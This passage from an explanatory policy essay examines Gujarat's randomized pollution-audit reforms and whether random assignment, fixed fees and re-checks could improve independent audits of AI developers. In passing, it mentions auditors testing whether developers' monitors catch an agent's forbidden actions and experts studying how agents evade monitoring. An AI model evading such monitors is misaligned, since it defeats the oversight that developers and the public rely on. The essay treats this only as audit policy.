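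The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from the regulator, even after an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they found less than 1.5 times the limit.

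The size of the average reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

### Which of the reforms worked

Plants in the new system got all the reforms together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test each reform separately, and they expected some to fail without the others. An auditor who received higher pay but faced no re-checks could keep the extra money and still invent readings. Re-checks without random assignment would leave plants free to look for lenient auditors. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

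There is some weaker evidence about individual parts of the new system. Its auditors suddenly reported higher pollution at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, but auditors under the old system did not. This suggests that the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors under the old system also seemed to become more accurate after a re-check at one of their plants.

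Gujarat extended the reforms to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software assigns auditors at random, so that neither they nor the regulator can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed cost. 3ie, which helped pay for the study, also highlights random allocation and a predetermined fee in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. J-PAL's description of the statewide scheme does not mention re-checks or accuracy bonuses. If the state left them out, the experiment cannot show that the remaining reforms are enough.

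### Whether the results would carry over to AI

These results may apply to AI because auditors who depend on their clients have the same incentive whether they measure smoke or read safety reports. Unlike the other cases, the Gujarat study also includes a random comparison between auditors who depended on their clients and auditors who did not. But it tested a package of reforms in one industry over two years, and Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply elsewhere.

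The researchers could prove that auditors were wrong because pollution has an agreed measure. Two teams with the same equipment can sample the same chimney and compare the results with a legal limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre. A model's influence on its users has no comparable unit or limit. After reading the same conversations, one auditor might write that users "often deferred to the model", and another that they "found its advice useful and usually followed it". Rereading the conversations could not show that either auditor had lied, even if the second had chosen the wording to please the developer.

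Re-checks could still work for narrower questions. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of false beliefs in about 76 of every 100,000 conversations with Claude. If an auditor reported 76 and a second team found 150 in the same conversations using the same definitions, a regulator would have good reason to ask why, though it still wouldn't know whether 76 was too many. In one respect, re-checking a model would be easier than re-checking a factory, whose smoke disperses, because a developer can save the model and its records exactly as they were.

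Findings about human oversight are closer to pollution readings. An auditor can have an agent attempt 100 forbidden actions and count how many the developer's monitors catch, and another team can repeat the test. But in Illinois each developer writes its own framework, so there is still no common limit like the one for factories in Gujarat.

An accuracy bonus could even do harm. If auditors earned more when a second team agreed with them, they would have a reason to use familiar definitions and avoid unusual findings. The first auditor to notice a new kind of dependence on chatbots might lose the bonus even though the finding was correct.

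The earlier illustration shows why it matters whether bias can be proved. In it, a harsh report carried a 20% chance of losing future access worth 9, an expected loss of 1.8. Suppose an auditor faces the same expected loss for honesty, but the state re-checks 20% of audits, as in Gujarat, and bans any auditor it catches softening a report. If re-checks always expose softening, the expected loss from softening is also 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, equal to the loss from honesty. If the bias is in the wording and a re-check can prove it only one time in ten, the expected loss from softening is just 0.18, so the auditor does better to soften.

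With random assignment, an auditor no longer has to fear that an honest report will lose it the client, so the reform helps even if nobody can prove bias. Assignment and fixed pay are therefore the most promising parts of the Gujarat reforms for research on human influence, but they have not been tested without the re-checks that exposed the auditors' errors.

More accurate audits might not change developers' behaviour either. The worst factories in Gujarat probably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to punish them. No law limits how dependent a chatbot can make its users, so an honest report could change a developer's behaviour only by prompting customers, journalists or legislators to act.

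### Pooled fees and assigned auditors

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system for AI much like the one in Gujarat. Developers would pay compulsory fees, scaled to the amount of work, into a fund. An independent administrator would then select, assign and pay the evaluators. A separate body would decide which evaluators were qualified, and neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the fund. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the original evaluator nor the contributing developers could block the repeat tests.

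Parts of this have precedents. American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 to help fund the government's review of their products, and the PCAOB also runs on compulsory fees. A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta, for example, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust.

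The proposal would stop developers from choosing their assessors, as OpenAI did for its embedded assessments, or dropping one whose report they disliked. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation and might benefit from the fund, which is a reason to examine the proposal carefully. However, the Gujarat results support its central idea.

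The most practical objection to random assignment is the shortage of experts. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and more auditors volunteered for the new system than it needed. AI has far fewer qualified evaluators, and many have close professional or social ties to developers' staff. If only two teams can study how agents evade monitoring, random assignment offers little choice.

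Assigning auditors at random from a small group also would not correct a blind spot they all share. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that people in this field tend to think alike about AI's risks. A group of cyberattack specialists could produce honest reports for years without examining users' emotional reliance on AI. The proposed fund would pay for training and new methods, but these will take time, and Illinois needs auditors by 2028.

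Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year might suit complicated businesses, because an auditor needs time to learn how each one works. Longer assignments would also mean that scarce experts had to start again with a new developer less often. But bank examiners' experience suggests that auditors may become less objective the longer they stay, so two or three years might be a reasonable compromise.

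The other serious objection is that an official audit can create false confidence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could shop around for a top rating for securities containing risky mortgages, and investors trusted the rating. A weak audit of an AI developer might similarly be worse than none if customers stopped asking their own questions. The risk grows when a good result brings legal benefits, as in Connecticut's pilot scheme, which lets companies use a successful verification as supporting evidence in civil cases.

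Even an excellent audit can mislead people about subjects it did not cover. A parent who read that a developer had passed its Illinois audit might assume that the developer's chatbot was safe for a lonely teenager, though the auditor had checked only how the developer managed catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues would require each public statement to specify the product and uses examined and the limits of the evaluation. They would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding information.

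But their proposal gives the public less detail than the Illinois law does. The full report would go to the developer and the body that oversees evaluators, and in some cases to a regulator or court. The public would get a short statement of the overall result and its limits, and anonymous findings combined from many evaluations. For example, an assigned auditor could tell the oversight body exactly how a chatbot made its users dependent, while those users might learn only that the chatbot had failed its evaluation.
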